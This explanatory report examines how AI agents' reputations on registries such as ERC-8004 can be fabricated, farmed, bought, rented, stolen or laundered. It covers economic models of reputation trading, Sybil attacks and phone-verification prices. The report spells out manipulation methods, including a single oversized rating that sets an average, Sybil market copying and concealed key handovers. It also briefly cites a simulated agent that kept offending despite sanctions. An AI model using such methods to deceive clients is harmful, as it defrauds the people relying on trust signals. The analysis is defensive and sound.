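# Bought, Rented and Faked Reputation as a Threat to Trust in AI Agents

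## How AI agents are judged trustworthy, and how that trust can be acquired unearned

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by repeatedly acting and checking the results. Companies and individuals have begun to let such agents hire and pay other agents over the internet, often ones they have never dealt with. Agents judge these strangers by signals much like those a person checks when buying from a stranger online, such as the seller's star rating, the age of the account and sometimes a verification badge. A *trust signal* is any visible fact that helps someone decide whether to deal with a stranger. An *agent trust system* is a registry, marketplace or protocol that supplies trust signals about AI agents. The *principal* is the person or organisation that controls an agent or account and is accountable for it.

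On platforms for people, all of these signals can be bought or rented. Dealers build up accounts and sell them, reviewers write praise for money, and people rent out their verified identities. Whether the same trade is possible with AI agents depends on what their signals are attached to.

Suppose a wholesaler's buying agent needs 4,000 product descriptions translated and finds two agents that offer the work at the same price. One registered last week and has no ratings. The other registered in February and has an average rating of 96 out of 100 from 140 clients. With no other information, the buying agent should pick the established one. But that record has at least three possible explanations. The agent's principal may have done 140 jobs well. The principal may have done none and written the ratings from 140 accounts of its own. Or somebody else may have done the 140 jobs and sold the agent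 to the current principal on Tuesday. The buying agent cannot tell which explanation is true from the score, the number of ratings and the registration date alone.

### What each kind of signal is supposed to prove

Feedback is the ratings, comments and complaints that earlier clients left. It should prove that independent clients really dealt with the agent and were satisfied, so it fails if the clients are not independent or the dealings never took place.

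An agent's history is the part of its record that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as its registration date, number of completed jobs and series of payments. This history is supposed to show that the agent has been around long enough for misconduct to surface and that its principal has something to lose by cheating now. An *aged account* is one that a buyer values for its old creation date and existing history.

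Verification is a third party's statement that it checked something, such as who the principal is, which code the agent runs or whether a piece of work is correct. It is evidence only about the thing checked, at the time of the check. A badge showing that a company was verified is not evidence that its translations are good, and a proof that a certain program ran does not show who controlled it.

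Behind all three lies one assumption, which is that the past on display belongs to whoever will receive the next payment.

### ERC-8004, a working example

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public standard through which agents from different organisations could find and assess one another. The standard runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry for a fee, known as gas, and nobody can delete one unnoticed. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that runs the same way for every caller. A wallet consists of a public address and a private key, and whoever has the key controls the address. Opening a wallet doesn't require a name, so one person can open a thousand. When a single principal secretly controls many identities, each is called a *Sybil identity*.

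The standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains by mid-May, most of them placeholders without a working service. The standard has three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

Registering an agent creates an NFT, a unique token that its owner can transfer to any other address. The token's number becomes the agent's number, and because the registry assigns numbers in order, a low number is a sign of age. The token points to a registration file that gives the agent's name, a description and the network addresses where it answers. The owner can replace this file and can also appoint operators, which are other addresses with authority to manage the agent. The agent keeps the same number even if its description,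 server and model all change.

The first draft, by De Rossi and colleagues, listed NFT ownership and transfer only as a possible future direction. It tied each agent's number to a web domain and a blockchain address, but the holder of the address could use an update function to replace both, so a handover was possible from the start. The token made such handovers routine. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site lists marketplaces where people "browse, transfer, and manage agents" among the intended uses.

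Clients submit feedback to the reputation registry. Each entry includes the agent's number, a value, up to two tags naming what the value measures (such as uptime or quality) and, optionally, a link to a longer file. The contract files the entry under the agent's number, not under whoever owns the agent at the time. Clients can revoke their feedback, which flags the entry without removing it.

Anyone may rate an agent except its current owner and operators, whose ratings the contract rejects. The check compares addresses, and Xiong and colleagues point out that an owner can get round it by funding a fresh wallet. Earlier drafts also required the agent to authorise a client before that client could leave a rating. This would have kept out malicious strangers, but a principal can authorise its own puppet accounts as easily as real customers, and Sybil attacks would remain possible, according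 to Ethereum's text. The deployed contracts drop the requirement, which leaves the agent open to smears as well as false praise.

The registry computes no official score. A summary function returns the plain average of the ratings from a list of reviewers that the caller must supply. Xiong and colleagues show that if an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* brings the mean to any target τ. With 20 ratings averaging 60 and a target of 90, that rating is 21 × 90 − 20 × 60 = 690, which the contract accepts because it allows values up to 10<sup>38</sup>. If a buyer's software caps every value at 100, the attacker needs 60 perfect ratings. The *attack cost*, the least an attacker must spend to reach a given score, rank or level of access, is then 60 transaction fees, and the median fee is a few cents or less. A good list of reviewers would prevent this, but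 the reviewer-rating services that the standard's drafters expected to decide who belongs on it do not yet exist.

The agent's payment wallet is initially the owner's address, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. CryptoSlate explains the signature as a guard against hijackers who use an agent's good reputation to collect payments for themselves. When the token is transferred, the contract clears the wallet address, so clients don't keep paying the previous owner and the new owner has to prove control of a wallet. These rules are a sensible precaution against misdirected payments, but they do little against purchased reputation, because a buyer can sign with its own wallet and keep the agent's ratings, number and registration date.

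Payment takes place outside the standard, commonly through x402, a protocol led by the crypto company Coinbase and named after the web's long-unused "payment required" status code. A buying agent requests a service over the web, the seller's server returns an invoice, the buyer signs a payment, often in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the server delivers. Neither side needs an account with the other. The payment leaves an entry on the ledger, which a client can cite as a receipt in its feedback file. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, calls a review with a receipt a much stronger signal than a bare score. It is stronger, but the registry neither requires receipts nor checks them. A receipt also proves only that money moved from one wallet to another, so a principal who holds both wallets can produce one and keep the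 money.

The validation registry is for work whose quality cannot be established by ratings alone. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and points it to the inputs and outputs of a job, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own deposit at risk, check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or rely on secure hardware that can attest which code it ran. Because the agent's side picks the validator, a buyer who sees a perfect score still needs to check who gave it. Singh reports that the developers withdrew this registry for rework and that it is not part of the official deployment, so anyone who wants verification must currently get it elsewhere. One proposal on Ethereum's standards site would have outside providers fetch an agent's registration file and check items in it, such as the smart contract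 it lists.

Following the order Singh describes, the wholesaler's buying agent would search the identity registry for translators, fetch each candidate's registration file and look up its feedback. It would then contact the one it prefers, pay the invoice and leave its own rating with the receipt attached. The buying agent bases its whole decision on the feedback it looks up, which for the established agent is 140 ratings under a number dating from February.

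### Six routes to trust that nobody earned

| Route | What the attacker does | Signals it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricate | Produces favourable ratings or dealings itself, usually through Sybil identities | Feedback, and counts of jobs or payments |
| Farm | Creates accounts and builds up their history, to sell or misuse them later | History, above all age |
| Buy | Takes over an identity from the principal who built it up | Feedback and history, and verification until someone repeats the check |
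| Rent | Operates under an identity that its owner keeps | All three, including checks on who the owner is |
| Steal | Takes the key or password | All three, until the owner or a platform reacts |
| Launder | Passes bought or fabricated reputation through another account, score or platform | Checks on where a reputation came from |

Faking a reputation takes fewer accomplices than buying or renting one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for each other. A stranger who consults the reputation pool then sees what looks like a popular counterparty with many independent endorsements, and a genuine warning is easily missed among them. Some people already run large numbers of agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million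 agents to only about 17,000 people. Many of those people may run their agents openly, so the ratio does not measure how many identities are Sybils, but it does show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

*Account farming* means creating accounts and letting them build up age and history before misusing them. Nobody can backdate an entry on a public ledger, so an attacker who wants a two-year-old agent must register one and wait two years, or find someone who did. Attackers can farm reviewer accounts too, since a wallet that has given plausible ratings for a year will pass filters that would catch one opened yesterday.

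A sale is easier to spot than a farmed account, at least in principle, because the ledger records every transfer of the token. Singh advises buyers to look for ownership changes before they trust a history. But control can change without a transfer of the agent's token. The seller may simply hand over the private key, or the token may be tied to another one. ERC-8217, another proposal on Ethereum's standards site, binds an agent's identity to a "master" NFT, such as a character from a collection. The proposal has an innocent purpose, to keep the agent together with its character. But whoever buys the master controls the agent, and the agent's own ownership record never changes. A buyer who follows Singh's advice and reads only that record would miss the *change of control*, the moment when a different principal begins to operate an identity.

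Rental leaves even less visible evidence than a sale. The owner keeps the token and lets a tenant's software answer at the agent's listed address, so a check on the owner's identity still passes. Theft looks much like a sale from the outside, except that the victim has a reason to report it.

*Reputation laundering* makes bought or fabricated reputation look earned by passing it through another account, score or platform. For example, a rating service might turn forged feedback into a score under its own brand, and clients would see only the branded score. Laundering may also be possible through ERC-8004, which lets an agent's registration file list identities that the agent supposedly holds on other blockchains. Xiong and colleagues note that these links are self-declared and unverified. An agent with no record could therefore point to one that belongs to someone else. RNWY, which sells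 non-transferable agent identities and so has an interest in the matter, used the term more broadly in *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026), applying it to any purchase of an agent's identity.

### False records and wrong holders

These six routes involve two kinds of falsehood. *Fabricated reputation* consists of ratings or history produced by the party they favour, with no honest dealings behind them. *Transferred reputation* is a history that one principal earned and another now uses after buying, renting or stealing it. Every line of a transferred history may be true, but it misleads because the party using it did not earn it.

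Fabricated reputations need different defences from those that have been bought or rented. A prospective client can guard against fabrication by checking whether the dealings took place, for example by demanding receipts, examining whether the reviewers are independent, or having somebody repeat the work. An honestly built record that has since been sold or rented out passes all of these tests, because the past clients exist, paid and were satisfied. The prospective client also needs to know whether the principal who satisfied them still controls the agent. That requires either a way to detect a change of control or a *binding*, which ties a reputation to something the holder cannot easily hand over, such as a person, a legal entity, a device or a deposit. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, uses a binding that makes the agent's identity non-transferable.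 Other proposals would tie the identity to a credential that belongs to one human being. Such bindings do not prevent forged ratings, because a principal can still fabricate a good record for an identity it cannot sell.

A reputation can be both faked and sold. A reputation farmer may give an agent a year of invented customers and then sell it, so the buyer holds a false record that someone else built. Reid and colleagues name resistance to Sybil identities as a requirement for any reputation system among agents, and find that no deployed system meets it. Meeting that requirement would still not prevent the sale of honestly earned histories.

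Transferring an agent's reputation is not always fraudulent, because the skill that earned it can be transferred too. When someone sells a personal seller account, the care and skill behind its ratings stay with the seller. An agent's skill lies largely in its model, instructions and data, which can go to the buyer. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token standard for securely passing the private data that make up an agent's capabilities to a new owner. If the translation agent is transferred complete and unaltered, its old ratings remain decent evidence of how well it translates, but they are poor evidence of whether the new owner will deliver after payment or leave the software unchanged. An ERC-8004 sale need not include any software, so the buyer can get the number and its history and use them for a different agent.

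Legitimate owners also need to move their records. In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer of payment agents for companies describes a regulated custodian that holds a company's signing key. Payments and feedback then accumulate under the custodian's key, and the company loses that history if it changes custodian. A binding strict enough to prevent every sale could make honest firms lose their records in the same way.

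A record can become outdated even when the agent's principal stays the same. An AI developer in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that an agent's identity does not include its underlying language model, although a different model can behave quite differently. Singh similarly argues that a model update can change an agent's conduct overnight, so that earlier feedback describes the agent as it was before the update. The record is neither fabricated nor transferred, since the principal who earned it still holds it. To a client, though, this may look the same as a sale, because good ratings are followed by a sudden change in the work.

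### What must hold for evidence from human platforms to apply

Most of the evidence on trade in reputation comes from platforms where people deal with each other, such as online shops, social networks, freelance sites and code-sharing sites. Agent trust systems are new, so direct evidence about them covers months rather than the decades available for human platforms. Whether findings from human platforms apply to agents depends on several conditions, some of which hold better than others.

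The motives for buying or forging reputation carry over best to AI agents, because the buyers and forgers would still be people and companies, like those who buy aged accounts today. The reviewers are largely people and companies too. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that feedback came mostly from ordinary wallets and that dealings between agents were rare.

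The record must also be separable from the person who earned it. On a human platform, that usually means handing over a password and risking that the operator notices the new device. ERC-8004 has transfer built in, so evidence from human platforms probably understates how easily an agent's reputation can be transferred.

The reputation also has to be worth buying. People pay for a seller account with good ratings because customers spend money there, but most registered agents have hardly any customers. Xiong and colleagues put the median agent's receipts on Base, one of the three blockchains they studied, at 70 cents over about three months. A price list from the market for human accounts therefore shows what dealers can supply and at what price, but not that anyone would pay as much for an agent today.

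Buyers must also respond to the signal, and the analogy is weakest here. A person skims a star rating, but a buying agent could read all 140 entries, trace the money behind each reviewer and check for a recent sale before ordering. It could also sort the candidates by average score and take the top one. Studies of human shoppers can't show which it will do, because that depends on its instructions and its model.

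The operator of a shopping site can see users' devices, locations and private messages, and can close accounts. An open agent registry has no such operator, but its records are public and permanent, so anyone can search them for traces of manipulation that a platform would keep private. Detection rates from human platforms could therefore be too high or too low for agents, and only measurements on agent systems can show which.

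## What economic and formal models predict when a reputation can be sold

Economists were studying the sale of reputations well before there were AI agents, because firms often change hands and keep their names. In most of their models, they look for an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. They can use such a model to work out which buyers gain most from a good record and how the answer changes when customers can see the sale, but not to establish how many accounts are on sale or at what price.

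### Why buyers pay for a name

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which summarises its past performance. Customers cannot tell a good provider from a bad one in advance, and they do not see when a name changes owners.

Suppose customers pay $50 for a job from a provider with a new name and $80 for the same job from one with a good record. A newcomer who takes over the better name earns $30 more on the first job, so the newcomer is willing to pay for the name. A retiring owner no longer needs it and sells. Customers know that such sales happen but cannot tell which names have been sold, so they pay less to every provider with a good name, including those who earned it themselves.

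Tadelis proved that no equilibrium exists in which only good providers buy good names. If only good providers bought them, a good name would guarantee quality and customers would pay the most for it. A bad provider could then buy one and collect the same high price on its first job. Hakenes and Peitz (2006) explain in *Observable Reputation Trading* that bad providers want good names so much because they can get a good record only by buying it, while good providers can earn their own. In Tadelis's market, the score of 96 in the previous section's translation example would still be evidence of quality, but weaker evidence than if names couldn't be sold.

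The same market can also improve behaviour. An owner about to retire has no future customers to lose, so they are tempted to do the last jobs badly. But if they can sell the name, those jobs affect its price. In the model in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), old owners have exactly as strong an incentive to work hard as young ones. This is probably the best argument for letting people sell agents. A principal who plans to leave the translation business in June has a reason to serve clients properly in May if they can sell the agent afterwards.

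That incentive ends when the name is sold, and the next client deals with the buyer. Tadelis found that abler buyers cannot outbid less able ones for good names, so the market does not direct names to people who will look after them. He also found that letting clients see the trade can leave society worse off, because it removes the retiring owner's reward. In the working-paper version, he warns that the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public.

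Not every model finds a benefit. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with overlapping generations of sellers and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names failed to improve the quality sold and sometimes made outcomes worse. In Marvel and Ye's *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), good sellers are more likely to find a buyer for their trademark when they retire, but the trademark market lowers what their reputation earns them while they work. Whether a resale market helps on balance therefore depends on the modelling assumptions, and nobody has measured those for AI agents.

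### Who wants the best records

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, working paper 1998, final version 2001) examines which owners want which reputations. In its model market, inept firms can produce only low quality, while competent firms choose between high and low. Customers get noisy signals of quality, so good work sometimes disappoints them and poor work sometimes pleases them. They pay according to the quality they expect from a firm's record (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Reputation in Markets*, lecture slides, 2024). Occasionally a firm leaves, and competent and inept newcomers compete to take over its reputation.

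Competent newcomers mostly buy average reputations and build them up. Inept newcomers find it profitable to buy either low or high reputations, and they run down the high ones.

An example, again with invented figures, shows why. Suppose a competent provider satisfies 90% of clients and an inept one 40%. If clients are initially 50% sure that a provider is competent, one success raises their confidence to 69% and one failure cuts it to 14%. If they are initially 99% sure, one success adds only about half a percentage point and one failure still leaves them 94% sure. A competent buyer therefore has little room to improve a top reputation. An inept buyer can fail twice in a row and still have clients who are 73% sure of its competence.

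A plain average, like the one ERC-8004's summary function returns, reacts even more slowly than those clients, who at least update sensibly. If the buyer of the established translation agent cheats 15 clients and each leaves a zero, the average over 155 ratings is still 86.7. The longer the honest history, the more clients its new owner can cheat before the average looks bad, so a cheat would most want to own the records that reassure clients most.

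The bad firms in Mailath and Samuelson's model are inept rather than dishonest, but a fraudster is in much the same position because neither can maintain a good record. The model's result also depends on customers not noticing that the firm has changed hands.

### When customers can see the sale

Hakenes and Peitz studied visible sales, using doctors' practices in Germany as their example. When a doctor retires and sells the practice, the patients notice. Privately insured patients are the most profitable, because doctors may charge them a multiple of the standard fee, and they are also the most likely to leave. Hakenes and Peitz cite an estimate from a guidebook for doctors that 30% of these patients switch after a change of owner.

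In one model of the sale of medical practices, patients learn a doctor's quality from one treatment. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of privately insured patients soon loses them, while a good doctor keeps them for years. Good doctors can therefore afford to bid more, so they get the best practices. Patients who understand this have no reason to leave when a practice is sold, so its reputation keeps its price even though the sale is public.

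This conclusion is much more optimistic than Tadelis's, largely because the two models treat reputation differently. A practice's reputation exists only among its own patients, so a doctor who treats them badly loses what he paid for. In Tadelis's model, every potential customer knows the name. An agent registry is closer to Tadelis's model because any stranger can read the score, and a cheated client who leaves can be replaced by another who has just looked it up. But a token transfer on a public ledger is visible, like the sale of a practice, and neither model covers the visible sale of a reputation that everyone knows.

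An agent that depends on repeat orders from a few companies might be sold much as a professional practice is, with careful buyers outbidding careless ones. There is little reason to expect this for an agent that serves one-off clients. Making sales visible also doesn't help if clients' software ignores the transfer record or the seller hands over the private key instead of recording a transfer. In those cases, the models with hidden sales are the better guide.

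Audits could also separate honest buyers of reputations from dishonest ones. A summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describes a model by Xu, Chen and Whinston of trade in online accounts such as eBay's. In the model, random audits backed by contracts such as warranties make a good reputation unprofitable for sellers who mean to cheat, so honest and dishonest sellers choose different accounts. But an open agent registry has no operator to carry out the audits or enforce the contracts.

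### Discarded names and distrusted newcomers

A cheat with a ruined reputation needs a new name, but it may not have to buy an established one. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that residential plumbing firms with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean were 133% more likely to change their names. Firms with longer track records were less likely to do so.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models the harm that free name changes do to everyone else. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each identity has done before. After each round, a share α of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them.

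Almost everyone cooperates when players cannot change identities, because others punish defectors in the next round. But if players can change identities at will, a player can defect, gain an extra point and return as a newcomer. Established players must therefore treat newcomers badly enough to make starting over unattractive. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying one's dues", the newcomer cooperates while the veteran defects with some probability *q*.

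In a large population with very few mistakes, the smallest *q* that works is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. If a tenth of the players leaves each round, veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Each time, the pair earns 1 point between them where cooperation would have earned 2. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, so the expected loss per newcomer is (1 − α)*q* = 1/(2 − α), or about half a point. Spread over an average stay of 1/α rounds, that leaves each player with

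1 − α/(2 − α)

points per round, or 0.947 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium does significantly better. Cooperation survives free identities, then, but honest newcomers pay for it.

The model has no market in old identities. Adding one would weaken the dues, because a cheat could buy a veteran's identity and skip the bad treatment that newcomers get. Veterans who are leaving have no further use for their identities and might sell them at almost any price. If that price is lower than the dues, it becomes the real cost of starting again. An agent registry that makes clients wary of newcomers therefore also creates demand for aged accounts.

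Friedman and Resnick considered replacing the dues with an entry fee, which would let newcomers enjoy full trust from the start. But players differ in wealth, and in one example a poor player feels a fee a hundred times as strongly as a wealthy one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and re-entering is about 111 points, while a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in total. A fee or deposit that deters a well-funded fraudster could similarly keep out a small honest developer.

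Friedman and Resnick preferred what they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary checks who a person is and certifies a single pseudonym for each area of activity. The person sends the pseudonym in disguised form, the intermediary signs it without being able to read it, and the person removes the disguise and keeps the signature. Other players then know that the holder cannot return under a second certified name, but not even the intermediary knows which person holds the pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick saw that someone could collect several identifiers by using other people's true identities, but expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. The trade in rented identities on human platforms suggests that at least some people will do so for money.

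### Why fake identities are so hard to exclude

That scheme would be hard to run without its intermediary. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many parties, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Those assumptions matter because a computer can test little about strangers on a network except what they are able to do. If it gives every identity a hard calculation and counts the answers, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. If the tests do not all run at the same time, the attacker can reuse one machine for each test. In ERC-8004, the corresponding test is a transaction fee of a few cents, so an attacker can create as many fake reviewers as they are willing to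 pay for.

A system that cannot keep fake identities out can try to use a scoring rule that they cannot influence. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric rule has this property, though some asymmetric rules do. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom and how, so renaming the participants would not change their scores.

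Someone can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the whole market. Suppose there are 50 translation agents and 1,000 clients. The principal of the worst agent registers 1,050 Sybil identities and has them repeat every original rating among themselves, so that one of them receives the same ratings as the best agent. A symmetric rule must give the two the same score, so the principal now controls an agent that ties for first place.

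An asymmetric rule calculates scores from a particular starting point, usually the person asking. It might count only ratings that connect through a chain of dealings to clients the asker already trusts. The copied market has no such connection, so its ratings don't count. *MeritRank* (2022) contrasts global scores, which are vulnerable to Sybil identities even in sophisticated forms such as PageRank, with personalised scores, which give credit only along a path from a chosen starting point. *Anduin* (2026), for example, caps a stranger's score based on how much the buyer has paid providers it knows. ERC-8004's summary function can produce either kind of score. Buyers get a personal score if they supply their own list of trusted reviewers, and a symmetric average if they supply everyone.

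Someone who buys an honest record gets its score, no matter how well the scoring rule resists Sybil attacks. If the rule makes good scores impossible to fake, cheats have to buy them, which may raise the price.

### When buying a reputation pays

How much a cheat would pay comes down to a simple comparison. Let *P* be the price of the identity and *L* the expected loss on handover, for instance because the seller takes the account back or the platform freezes it. Let *g* be the gain from each cheated job and *N* the expected number of such jobs before detection puts an end to them. A purchase pays when

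*P* + *L* < *g* × *N*.

If a reputation costs $200 and the buyer gains $20 from each of 15 cheated jobs before detection, the cheating brings in $300. These figures are illustrative, and real prices for human accounts vary widely. The purchase is profitable as long as the expected handover loss stays below $100. If a failed handover leaves the buyer with nothing for the $200, the buyer can accept a failure rate of up to one in three.

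If the marketplace limits what an agent can take from any one job to $5, fifteen jobs bring in $75, and the buyer loses $125 even if the handover goes perfectly. To break even, the buyer would need 40 jobs before detection, instead of 10 without the cap. If each cheated job has the same independent chance of exposing the buyer, the purchase is unprofitable when that chance is above 2.5% with the cap, or above 10% without it.

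The calculation depends on an accurate *N*, which is difficult to know for software. A dishonest human seller works through orders one by one, so complaints start to take effect while the seller is still working. An agent could accept 200 jobs in an hour, worth $1,000 at $5 each, before the first client has noticed anything. A limit on the value of each job therefore needs a limit on the number of unfinished jobs as well, so that together they cap the total a new owner can take before the first complaint has any effect.

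The rule also covers only buying a reputation. An attacker who could profit from buying one may still find it cheaper to farm an account or fabricate ratings, and the attack cost is the lowest of the three. The value of *g* also depends on the reputation being sold. Better records attract bigger jobs, so the most expensive purchases may also be the most profitable.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model around this last point. The business an agent handles grows with its reputation. On every dollar of it, honest work earns a fee *f*, period after period. Cheating captures a larger share θ, but only once, and the agent must then start again with almost no record. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 gives the value today of a dollar earned next period. If reputations change slowly and the agent has no money at stake, a better reputation makes cheating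 more tempting whenever

θ > *f*/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues assume in most of their calculations that a cheat can take 70 cents of each dollar and that the honest fee is 6 cents. When β is 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20, which is more than the 70 cents from cheating, so a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. When β is 0.9, they are worth 60 cents, and each improvement in reputation makes cheating more attractive.

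The model describes an owner who might cheat, but the same comparison applies to one who might sell. A patient owner who values a dollar of business at $1.20 will not sell to a cheat who can get 70 cents out of it. An owner who values it at 60 cents might, and one who is leaving the market will accept almost any price. Owners with little future in the business are therefore the most likely to sell to cheats.

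Gatta and colleagues also looked at stakes, which are deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. Larger stakes generally made cheating profitable in fewer situations. But they also tied up money, and in the model even honest agents put less effort into quality as the required stake rose. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

### Can a reputation discipline an AI agent at all?

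All of these models assume that somebody behind the name cares about losing money. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that AI agents do not meet the conditions for reputation to work. Reputation informs clients and punishes misconduct, and both functions require the party with the record to persist, behave consistently and suffer when its standing falls. An agent is made of replaceable parts, including a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and a line of text can change its persona. The paper cites research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. The operator can also wipe the agent's memory or run a thousand copies of it.

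They use the term "config-swap laundering" for the weakness a developer pointed out in ERC-8004, in which an agent keeps its ratings after its model changes. They argue that punishment also fails, because a bad rating does not change the model's weights, and an agent that writes an apology today may have no record of the episode tomorrow. They conclude that reputation is structurally unsuited to such agents. They would prefer to restrict and monitor agents' actions in real time, and to tie each identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a fresh evaluation and resets the reputation. They leave open how small a change should count.

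The point about information is sound, and it applies to a sold agent as much as to a reconfigured one. But Hu and colleagues overstate parts of the formal argument. They write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for AI agents, when the theorem they cite rules out only symmetric ones. They also say that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free, whereas Friedman and Resnick found that most of it survives, though newcomers are worse off.

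Some evidence suggests that punishing an agent may achieve little. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in a study and kept offending. The agent had instructions in its profile to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. We can't generalize much from one agent instructed to make trouble, but the case shows that a penalty can fail when nobody changes the agent's instructions.

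The obvious reply is to punish the principal, the person or company that decides to buy an agent's identity, swap its model or cheat its clients, because that party can lose money regardless of what the agent remembers. *Guardrails Between Agents* also notes that courts, contracts and liability still reach the organisations that run agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, uses sanctions partly to alert operators that they need to step in.

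A penalty on the principal adds a cost to the left-hand side of the break-even rule. The purchase at $200 left a surplus of at most $100. A 5% chance of having to pay $2,000 has an expected cost of $100, which would cancel that surplus even if the agent learned nothing.

Hu and colleagues accept this reply for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, because the human who takes the blame may have understood and controlled very little. They expect it to fail for agents that have no principal. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also argue that linking each agent to a responsible human would solve only a small share of the problem, because agents may pursue goals that their principals never gave them. They propose that the law create companies that humans own and AI systems run, which could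 be sued and could lose their own property.

These worries concern principals who have lost control or do not exist. The buyer of a reputation, by contrast, is a principal who exists and knows what is going on but stays hidden. Gatta and colleagues observe that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity within the protocol without tying it to anyone who can be held to account. The chance of a penalty is then close to zero, however large the penalty is. Punishing the principal works only if something connects the identity to a person, a company or a deposit, and that connection has to follow the identity when it changes hands.

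## Price and stock data from markets for accounts and phone verification

The break-even rule needs a price for the identity, and the $200 used above was only an example. Researchers have collected real prices from markets for human accounts. Getting a new, empty account past a platform's phone check costs from a few cents to a few dollars. The median asking price for an existing account, often with followers and old posts, is $157.

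### The price of a phone check

Most online platforms verify new users by texting a code to their phone number. Vendors get around this check with SIM farms, which hold thousands of the SIM cards that connect phones to mobile networks. For a fee, a vendor receives the code on one of its own numbers and passes it to the customer, who then has a verified account with no history.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these vendors' daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team found 17 vendors and selected the ten with the most web traffic. It calculates the index from four of those ten at a time. A vendor qualifies only if software can freely read its prices and stock, according to the selection criteria quoted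 in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*. The index therefore covers vendors who sell openly, and private dealers may charge different prices.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average phone verification prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average was $0.08 for Shopify, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

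Prices are this low partly because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Dek explains that vendors recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others. If an agent registry introduced phone checks, vendors could sell verifications for it using cards they already own.

If a registry accepted ratings only from phone-verified clients, faking the translation agent's 140 ratings would take 140 verifications. At average prices, these would cost about $690 with Japanese phone numbers, $36 with American ones and $14 with British ones. An attacker will choose the cheapest country, so the protection for a registry that accepts numbers from everywhere depends on the price of the cheapest ones.

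Phone verifications are unlikely to run short. Vendors list millions of them for each of the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil and Canada. The number of SIM cards is smaller than these listings suggest, because vendors can list the same card under hundreds of platforms.

Prices rise only slightly with demand. The Cambridge team examined the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, or about 11 and 15 cents on the global average prices. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute this to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so a foreign influence campaign needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account from any country can post about an election elsewhere. If they are right, showing where an account comes from makes it somewhat more expensive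 to fake. The team suggests that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, but notes that many vendors already sell ways to evade such labels.

### Why some numbers cost more

The Cambridge researchers also tested the vendors' product by trying to verify American Facebook accounts. They succeeded in 21% of attempts with one large provider and over 90% with another. If the buyer also has to pay for failures, a successful verification priced at 26 cents costs an average of $1.24 at the first provider and at most 29 cents at the second. Some platforms also ban the internet address behind a failed registration.

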